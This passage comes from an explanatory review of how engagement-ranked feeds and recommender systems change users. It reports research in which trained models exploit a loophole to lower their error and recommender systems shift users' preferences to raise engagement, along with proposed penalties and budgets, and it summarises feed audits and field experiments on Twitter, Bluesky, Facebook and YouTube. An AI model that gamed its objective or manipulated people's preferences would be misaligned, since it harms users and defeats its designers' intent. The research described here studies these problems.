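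The first test is a small prediction problem. At every step, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total average squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time gives an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first.

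Ordinary training reduces the error on the current step, and moving the second prediction away from zero increases that error, so models trained this way almost never used the loophole. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A model that happens to use the loophole tends to have a lower error, so the outer loop copies it. With large populations, the models often ended up using the loophole, even though the measure of performance had not changed.

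In a second test, a myopic agent played a game against its own previous move, and the outer loop again revealed the hidden incentive. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed in three of five runs even with γ at 0 and no outer loop. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it made a move that improved the next round, the current round had often already been improved by the same move. Q-learning wrongly credited that benefit to the current move.

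Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of making an environment easier goes to the next learner. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with some small populations.

Context swapping did not work well in the researchers' simulation of a news recommender. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and how much the top article interested users affected how likely they were to return. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. More accurate systems might change users more in any case, so the researchers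 compared systems with equal accuracy. The outer loop caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy.

### Penalising the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose estimating how a ranking system would change users' preferences before it is deployed. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers users' preferences and how those preferences change, and can simulate the same users with a different ranking system.

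They tested this on simulated users, because real users' true preferences are unknown. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, and users moved towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users chose less randomly and were therefore easier to engage. A reinforcement learning system drove users into one of these areas, and a myopic system pushed them the same way but less strongly.

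The researchers scored users' choices by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items. They call preference changes under the random feed "natural preference shifts". They used the sum of the three scores to train the systems that had a penalty, and only the first score to train the others.

| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by random-feed preferences |
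|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the most engagement, but its users' choices had almost no value when judged by the preferences they started with. The penalty largely corrected this. It also reduced engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That left the penalised system with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, so a platform that chooses between versions by engagement would reject it.

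The researchers repeated the test using only what the model had learned from the records. The model still ranked the systems in the right order, but it overrated the one without a penalty, estimating that its three scores added up to 7.17 when the actual total was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model could therefore underestimate how much its feed was changing people.

The penalty also has to be large enough. In the toy example, a user with the original tastes would click on 4 of the 20 narrow posts and 6 of the 20 varied posts. If w is the total weight on these click counts, the narrow feed scores 10 + 4w and the varied feed scores 6 + 6w, so the narrow feed wins unless w is at least 2. Carroll and colleagues gave each of their two penalty terms the same weight as engagement. If a random feed would not have changed this user's tastes, w is 2 and the two feeds tie at 18.

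### How far real systems look ahead

The researchers built the changes they study into all three simulations by assuming that opposing articles polarise people, that seeing a topic increases interest in it, or that some preferences are easier to satisfy. The results show that training can find and use such an effect if it exists, but they can't show how strong it is in real people, or whether a real system has enough data to find it among everything else that affects clicks.

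Companies have used reinforcement learning in live products, and the published gains vary widely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system that helped rank new items on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. In a one-week test, it raised page views of those items by 8.67% and the value of their sales by 18.03%. However, the system planned ahead for an item's early life, not for changes in a user's tastes.

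On YouTube, whose recommendations are closer to a social feed, the gains were much smaller. A system from 2019 chose some of the candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked. The largest improvement in watch time was 0.85%, which came from accounting for the system proposing several videos at once. Including some randomly varied recommendations in the training data added 0.07%.

Each test behind these figures compared the system with its own previous version, and Rawat notes that none of them varied the discount factor, so the figures don't measure what YouTube gained by looking ahead. The system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation in March would get no credit for giving someone a taste that increases their viewing in May. But a few hours is long enough for a series of videos to draw someone into a subject. A slow change over months can also consist of many small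 steps that each increase viewing the same evening, and a short horizon would reward every one of them.

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop certain notifications, with a penalty for each one sent. According to Rawat, the new system increased activity and meaningful interactions compared with the one it replaced. Facebook retrained it daily on the data it generated, and its advantage in A/B tests started near zero and grew. The developers attribute this growth to training data that increasingly came from the new system's own decisions. The advantage could also have grown because users gradually got used to responding to notifications, and the A/B comparison alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

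### A/B tests as a slow outer loop

A platform that uses A/B tests to choose between versions of its feed has something like an outer loop around its ranking model. Even if the model is myopic and optimises only for a single click, a version of the feed can win a two-week test by changing its users over those two weeks. Suppose one version happens to show more of the narrow theme from the toy example. Its users develop the taste during the test, its average rises from 6 clicks to 10, and the company releases it.

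Companies' tests of feature versions are only analogous to population-based training, and their feedback loop is probably much weaker. Krueger and colleagues found that hidden incentives showed up more often with larger populations and more frequent selection. A company compares a few versions of a feature over weeks, while the outer loop in their experiments could select from a large population every few steps. Small effects on users' taste may also be lost among the many other reasons one version beats another. However, platforms have run such tests for many years, and with millions of users even a tiny difference can decide which version wins.

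Retraining can then make the change last. Once users' tastes have changed, a model trained on their recent clicks predicts that they will click on the narrow theme and ranks it higher, even without long-horizon training.

The analogy suggests a version of context swapping for A/B tests. If a company reassigned users at random every day, people whose tastes had changed would be spread evenly across the groups, so the version that changed them would gain no advantage in the test. But the test would also miss benefits that build up slowly, such as users' trust in a feed that doesn't mislead them. Context swapping also failed in the news simulation, which is another reason for caution.

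### Evidence from live platforms

Two recent field experiments come close to measuring changes in taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week experiment at Netflix with about a million users in each of eight groups. Each group saw more recommendations of one kind, such as series instead of films, in place of randomly chosen others. The experiment was meant to measure how much prominence affects what people choose. People may watch more series because series are easier to find that month, without liking them any more.

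The other is the sleep-reminder experiment in China. Luo and colleagues attribute its lasting effect mainly to what the system had learned about its users. The ranking had changed along with users' behaviour, so the data can't show how much they themselves had changed.

A cleaner test would give two random groups different feeds for several months, then give both the same feed and keep its ranking model from adapting to either group. Any difference in what the groups chose after that would have to come from changes in the users. The test would need to run long enough to distinguish a lasting change in taste from a habit that fades within weeks.

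### Which changes are unwanted

Even a perfect measurement of how a feed changes people would not show which changes to prevent. People's tastes change without the feed too, and people often welcome the change. A penalty or limit has to compare the change with some baseline, and each possible baseline has problems.

The simplest baseline is what the user wanted at the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed. A system that still relied on that person's old preferences would keep showing them too little political content.

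The random feed in Carroll and colleagues' simulation allows for some change in users. It stands in for an ideal that nobody can observe, in which people see everything available and choose freely what to become interested in. But a random feed influences people too. If most of the available posts are about celebrities, it will mostly show those, and any interest in celebrities that it creates will count as natural.

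In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that such baselines leave out what people think of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. If a feed taught the second person to enjoy mushrooms, it would change their preferences in a way they wanted, but a penalty based on a random feed could wrongly discourage this. People also care how a change comes about. They may accept one they chose to work towards but resent the same change if someone else engineered it.

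Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation might change them, much as film ratings warn about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that they could reject an inference, such as that they love 1970s musicals. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a new burger restaurant may change what a person wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. But they acknowledge that a system might learn to change meta-preferences too, in which case the user would approve of the resulting changes to their ordinary preferences.

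In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limiting how much. At each step, they measure the distance between the user's expected preferences under the actual system and under a baseline system. One limit caps each of these distances, and a second, which they call an influence budget, caps their sum over the whole period.

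In the toy example, suppose the baseline leaves the click rate for the narrow theme at 20%. A rise to 60% is a distance of 0.4, which uses 6 units of budget over 15 posts. A budget of 3 would allow a rise to 40%. The narrow feed would then get 7 clicks, which is still more than 6, so the system would gain by changing the user as much as the limit allowed. The incentive disappears only if the budget is 2 or less.

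Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could move them the full permitted distance in one step. The formula also compares average preferences. If a feed pushed half its users left and half right by the same amount, the average would not move. A platform would have to apply the limit to each person separately to catch the kind of polarisation that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated.

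The proposal leaves the choice of baseline open. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and note that minimal intervention is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. They also discuss later work by Carroll and others, which would allow a system to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and perhaps little else does in practice. A feed also has no obvious way to do nothing, because it has to show its posts in some order. The chronological feed is the usual substitute, but it can also change people's tastes.

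## What engagement ranking shows people more of

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one shows which posts the ranking favours. Researchers collect the posts that each feed would show a person and count how many are angry, political or hostile. This is much faster than measuring a slow change in people's tastes.

### Twitter in early 2023

Milli and colleagues ran their Twitter audit with 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension copied the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed before that person could read them, and the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. On average, between two and three tweets appeared in both feeds.

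Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged how far it leaned left or right and whether it expressed hostility towards the author's opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

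| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | – |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | – |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
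| Reader's feelings about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger rose most. Of the political tweets that the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. The anger percentages are based only on whether a tweet was angry, while the 0.75 SD effect also reflects how angry it was.

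The ranked tweets made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to choose feeds that bring people back.

Overall, users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, and among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. But Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So for political tweets, what kept people on Twitter seems to have differed from what they said they wanted, as the two-selves model predicts can happen.

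Readers' own politics may have affected how they judged an author's anger, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results. The sample is a bigger limitation, because participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The ranked feed could also include strangers' tweets, and this wider pool may explain part of the difference. X has since replaced the ranking system the researchers studied.

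In a second audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) studied tweets published between 14 January and 7 February 2023. They found that the ranking reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. It boosted tweets that people had retweeted or quoted, but the boost was smaller near the top of the engagement range.

### Re-ranking by what users said they wanted

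To find out how much of this pattern came from the engagement target, Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the tweets they had already collected. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed, with ties broken at random.

This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based one, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. Both feeds drew on the same small pool of tweets, so the difference comes from how each feed selected them.

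However, the new feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A user who asked for less hostility could therefore see fewer tweets from their opponents but about as many attacks on them. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

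A small change to the scoring avoided much of this problem. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

The simulation could choose from fewer than 18 different tweets per user on average, and the engagement ranking had picked more than half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The simulation also used each user's actual answers, whereas a platform has to predict most of them and often does so poorly.

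Research on Facebook found the opposite for racial and religious groups. According to Milli and colleagues, Agan and others found that engagement ranking increased people's exposure to posts from their own group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than a racial or religious one, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it.

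### Three feeds on Bluesky in 2024

Researchers who audit X have to study whatever ranking the company uses, but on Bluesky, a smaller platform with open code, anyone can build a feed for others to use. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this feature to run an eight-week field experiment around the November 2024 presidential election. The participants were 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were already active on Bluesky.

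The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds:

- A chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- An engagement-based feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. It then favoured those that resembled posts the user had liked.
- A "diversified extremity" feed also used predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that were toxic or came from "superposters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. It raised political posts that software classified as constructive.

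"Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion.

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an increase over the chronological feed of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may describe outrage alone. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had 24 political posts in every 100, a 57.3% increase would make it about 38.

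Bluesky was changing quickly during the experiment. Posts, likes and new follows grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, as people left X and the election approached. In a sample of active users outside the experiment, those who had joined since September expressed more outrage than earlier members (by 0.29 SD) but were no more toxic. The supply of posts available to the feeds therefore changed during the experiment, although all three groups faced the same changes.

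The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one. It still showed more moralised and emotional content than Bluesky as a whole, while the chronological feed came close to the platform's actual mix. Part of the reduction in toxicity and outrage was built in, because the diversified feed's scoring formula penalised toxic political posts, although Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself". In the peer review file for Brady's paper, a referee made a similar point about an early version of the design, arguing that testing what the feeds contained was closer to checking that the algorithm worked than to producing a finding about users.

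Although its formula rewarded constructive posts, the diversified feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement-based feed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed outrage, which the engagement-based feed favoured. Superposters wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, so the diversified feed's penalty on superposters removed some of both.

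### How the Bluesky feeds affected perceptions and enjoyment

People shown the engagement-based feed saw their own side as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. The feed did not make toxic posts seem more common or more acceptable, although the researchers had expected these effects too.

Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on Bluesky by about 33 percentage points. People with the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts but overestimated their share by slightly less, about 29 points. The difference was no longer significant after the election.

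The feeds also affected people's estimates of how acceptable other users found toxic political posts. On a 100-point scale, estimates were about 5 points lower with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological feed, both before and after the election. In a model that accounts for how often people logged in, the pre-election estimates were about 2 points higher than users' actual ratings with the chronological feed, 3 points lower with the engagement-based feed and almost exactly right with the diversified feed.

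Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign that others disapprove. An earlier laboratory paper, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, reports a different effect in four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional content that favoured their own side, and this was linked to a stronger intention to post such content themselves. The simulation and the field experiment asked about somewhat different kinds of content, which may partly explain the conflicting results. Participants on Bluesky also had years of experience with other social media, so eight weeks of a new feed may have changed their views less than an unfamiliar simulated platform could.

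After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Enjoyment was self-reported, using statements such as "I look forward to engaging with content on BlueSky". The result is evidence that a feed with less outrage need not be duller, but it does not show how such a feed would affect a platform's engagement figures.

The experiment found no significant differences in how often people logged in, but this is a weak test because the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day. The feeds also had no detectable effect on how extreme people's views were on six issues, including abortion and gun control. The average difference between the engagement-based and chronological groups was under half a point on a 100-point scale.

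People with the engagement-based feed also did not respond more to the toxic posts it showed them. In one analysis, their engagement with toxic content was 1.56 percentage points lower than the chronological group's. Replacing the engagement-based feed with the diversified one did not significantly change engagement with toxic, moral or intergroup content.

Some of these null results may reflect the experiment's small size. Referees of the early design warned that effects on political attitudes are usually too small to detect with a few hundred people per group. The final sample was somewhat larger, but only 1,475 participants completed the study. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the findings may not apply to a platform with a different political mix.

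### Why a neutral target favours hostile posts

If hostile posts get more engagement than other posts, a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement will place them higher, even without a rule that rewards hostility.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side got more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. The data are correlational, so the content of the posts may not be the cause. For example, posts that attack opponents might come from accounts with keen followers, who would have engaged just as much with polite posts.

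An experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, described in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), comes closer to testing whether toxic content causes higher engagement. To study how toxic content affects engagement and users' welfare, they used a browser extension that hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Those users then engaged less with the platforms. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose engagement in its A/B tests, as Facebook did when it demoted posts that people considered "bad for the world".

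How much engagement a platform loses by reducing hostility may depend on how it does so and what it measures. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter by Piccardi and others, in which moving posts with strong hostility to the other political side further down the feed did not reduce liking or sharing. People who keep scrolling can still see a post that has been moved down, but not one that has been hidden. Likes and shares also do not measure the time people spend reading an argument without taking part.

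Outraged posts can spread even if most people ignore them. Suppose 10% of users engage with 50% of the outraged posts they see, the other 90% engage with 1%, and everyone engages with 5% of calm posts. The average rate for outraged posts is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%, so a feed that ranks by average engagement puts them above calm posts for everyone. Yet 90% of users are five times as likely to engage with a calm post, so a model that accurately predicted each person's response would show those users calm posts first.

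The Bluesky results fit this explanation. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts, but the engagement-based feed drew on what was popular across the whole platform. The toxic share peaked at 15.8% among posts from accounts people didn't follow and 10.0% among posts from accounts they did. Better personalisation might therefore reduce the hostility that most users see, although it would show the most combative tenth of users even more.

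### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

A filter bubble is a feed that mostly shows people views they already agree with. The writer and activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in a 2011 book. Because the term describes what a feed shows people, researchers can test for a filter bubble by counting the posts from each side.

In the Twitter audit, the ranking showed people more from the opposing side. The December 2023 version of the study by Milli and colleagues gives the shares of political tweets:

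| Source of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Tweets from the reader's own side were still three times as common as those from opponents, but the ranking had narrowed the gap. In a Facebook experiment around the 2020 US election, ranking increased posts from both sides, but increased those from the user's own side more. The effect of ranking therefore differs between platforms, and people's choices about whom to follow make their feeds one-sided even before ranking.

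Seeing more posts from opponents can also go together with more hostility towards them. The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected made readers feel worse about the other side, even though the ranking showed them more tweets from that side. If the ranking picks opponents' angriest posts, the additional posts readers see may be ones that insult them. How people feel just after reading a tweet doesn't establish whether the dislike lasts.

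A stronger accusation against YouTube is that its recommendations lead viewers step by step down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. This suggests that many viewers were looking for such videos, or at least had already chosen to follow their makers.

Researchers have also used automated accounts to separate the effects of recommendations from those of users' own choices. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave these accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued to watch what the person had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less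 partisan, and the difference was largest for accounts based on people who watched a lot of partisan material.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pushing typical viewers beyond their own choices at the time. It can't show how people acquired their viewing histories, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. It also provides little evidence about YouTube before 2019, when the company began to demote borderline videos. An automated account has no tastes that a video could change, so this method measures what the system offers but not how a person would respond.

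## Effects on political opinions and hostility

To learn whether feeds change people's politics, researchers have to alter the feeds and then survey the users, because counting posts can't show an effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched X's ranking on for some people and off for others. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept people on X's ranked feed but moved hostile political posts up or down within it.

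| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram | X | X |
| Period | September to December 2020 | July to September 2023 | Summer 2024 |
| Change | Chronological feed instead of ranked | Ranked or chronological feed, assigned at random | Hostile posts moved up or down |
| Length | Three months | About seven weeks | Seven days, after three unchanged days |
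| Participants | Consenting users | 4,965 active US users | 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans with some politics in their feeds |
| Policy attitudes | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on, no change when switched off | – |
| Feelings towards the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change | About 2 points in 100 |

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Outside academics ran the 2020 study with Meta. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), Meta could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

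People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Some of these changes might increase hostility and others reduce it, so their effects could have partly cancelled out.

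Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. The study was large enough to detect an average effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or just under 0.03 SD a year. The experiment therefore makes a large, quick effect unlikely, but it could have missed one as big as an average year's rise. Milli and colleagues note that it also could not measure any effect of ranking on what people post.

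### The dispute over emergency measures

The comparison group in this study got the ranking Facebook was using at the time, which the company changed during the experiment. Around the election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, many meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures.

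The public knows the details of only some of the measures. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) describes several from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. One reduced a post's distribution by the percentage likelihood, as estimated by software, that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely lost 60% of its distribution. Others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, or posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and the hate speech measure in early December, before the experiment ended on 23 December.

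Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 40 days into the experiment.

If the emergency measures caused that whole drop and applied throughout the study, ordinary ranking would still reduce untrustworthy content, but by only about half as much as the study reported. For example, if 10 in every 100 items in the chronological feed were untrustworthy, there would be about 6 under the emergency ranking and nearly 8 under the ordinary ranking. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with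 two or more reports against them.

Guess and colleagues stood by their results. They had written in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. They replied that they had always presented the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. Science published an editorial to make the caveat more prominent, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reported. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

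The criticism applies most directly to what the ranked feed contained, but it also matters for the result on attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary ranking made people more hostile than the emergency version did, the experiment would have underestimated the ordinary ranking's effect. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, so they offer no evidence that the ordinary ranking made people more hostile. But the experiment can't rule this out, because Facebook was not using its ordinary ranking for much of the test.

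### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation. They recruited X users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers assigned participants to a feed at random, regardless of which they had used before. This produced two experiments, one on switching the ranking on and one on switching it off.

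The table shows the results for people who had used the chronological feed.

| Outcome after about seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

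An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization did not change.

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one ended up with the same political views as those who stayed on the ranked feed. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because this comparison had 3,759 participants and the other had only 1,206.

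### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The ranked feed showed far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal ones (33.0%, compared with 32.0%). The ranked feed therefore leaned conservative only relative to the chronological feed, and still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

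People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher by the end of the experiment. This was a 60% increase, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 24%. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would probably already follow such accounts. They would still see those accounts' posts after switching to the chronological feed, because switching doesn't unfollow anyone.

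The evidence for this explanation is thinner than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers could check the followed accounts of only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed. Of these, 11.7% of those who switched and 8.0% of those who stayed followed at least one conservative account, a difference of about ten people. The figures on feed content also come from a small group.

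Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that different kinds of people used each feed before the experiment. Feeds were assigned at random during the experiment, but people who had previously used the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older and more likely to have a degree, and they used X more often and more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. They acknowledge, however, that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people to choose the chronological feed and also affect how they react to ranking. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they join, then switching some of them later.

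The same explanation could account for the Facebook result, since that study only switched ranking off for people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook and so lost contact with the accounts they followed. In a 2018 experiment, leaving reduced political polarization on a broad index, but not on the study's separate measures of affective polarization. In a 2020 experiment, leaving reduced support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments support the explanation only weakly, because leaving a platform changes much more than whom a person hears from.

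### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, so Piccardi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of one kind of content. They used a large language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

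A browser extension reordered each person's ranked feed before it appeared. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants, who saw 91% fewer of these posts than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 participants, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and exposure to hostile posts rose by 23%.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their comparison group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 points colder. Both 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 points warmer, and 0.17 to 4.79 points colder). The version published in Science, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports no detectable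 difference between Democrats and Republicans.

In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported an increase of about the same size. Effects on sadness were slightly smaller. Neither emotion still showed an effect in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

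Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization. They did not check whether the effect lasted beyond the next day, so the comparison describes only its size. The results also come only from partisans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened.

Surprisingly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect, because the researchers chose ones that matched the participant's politics. The intervals are also wide, so the true effects could differ considerably.

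Neither change had a statistically significant effect on engagement. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, a 16% reduction. In the other experiment, the figure rose from 4.48% to 5.46%. These differences could be due to chance in samples of this size, but a platform's own A/B tests include far more users and would detect much smaller real effects.

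Participants engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Engagement-based ranking could therefore increase hostility on X simply by showing people more politics. The experiment did not test this, because it reordered posts after X had ranked them and did not change the target X's ranking system optimises for.

### YouTube recommendations and opinions

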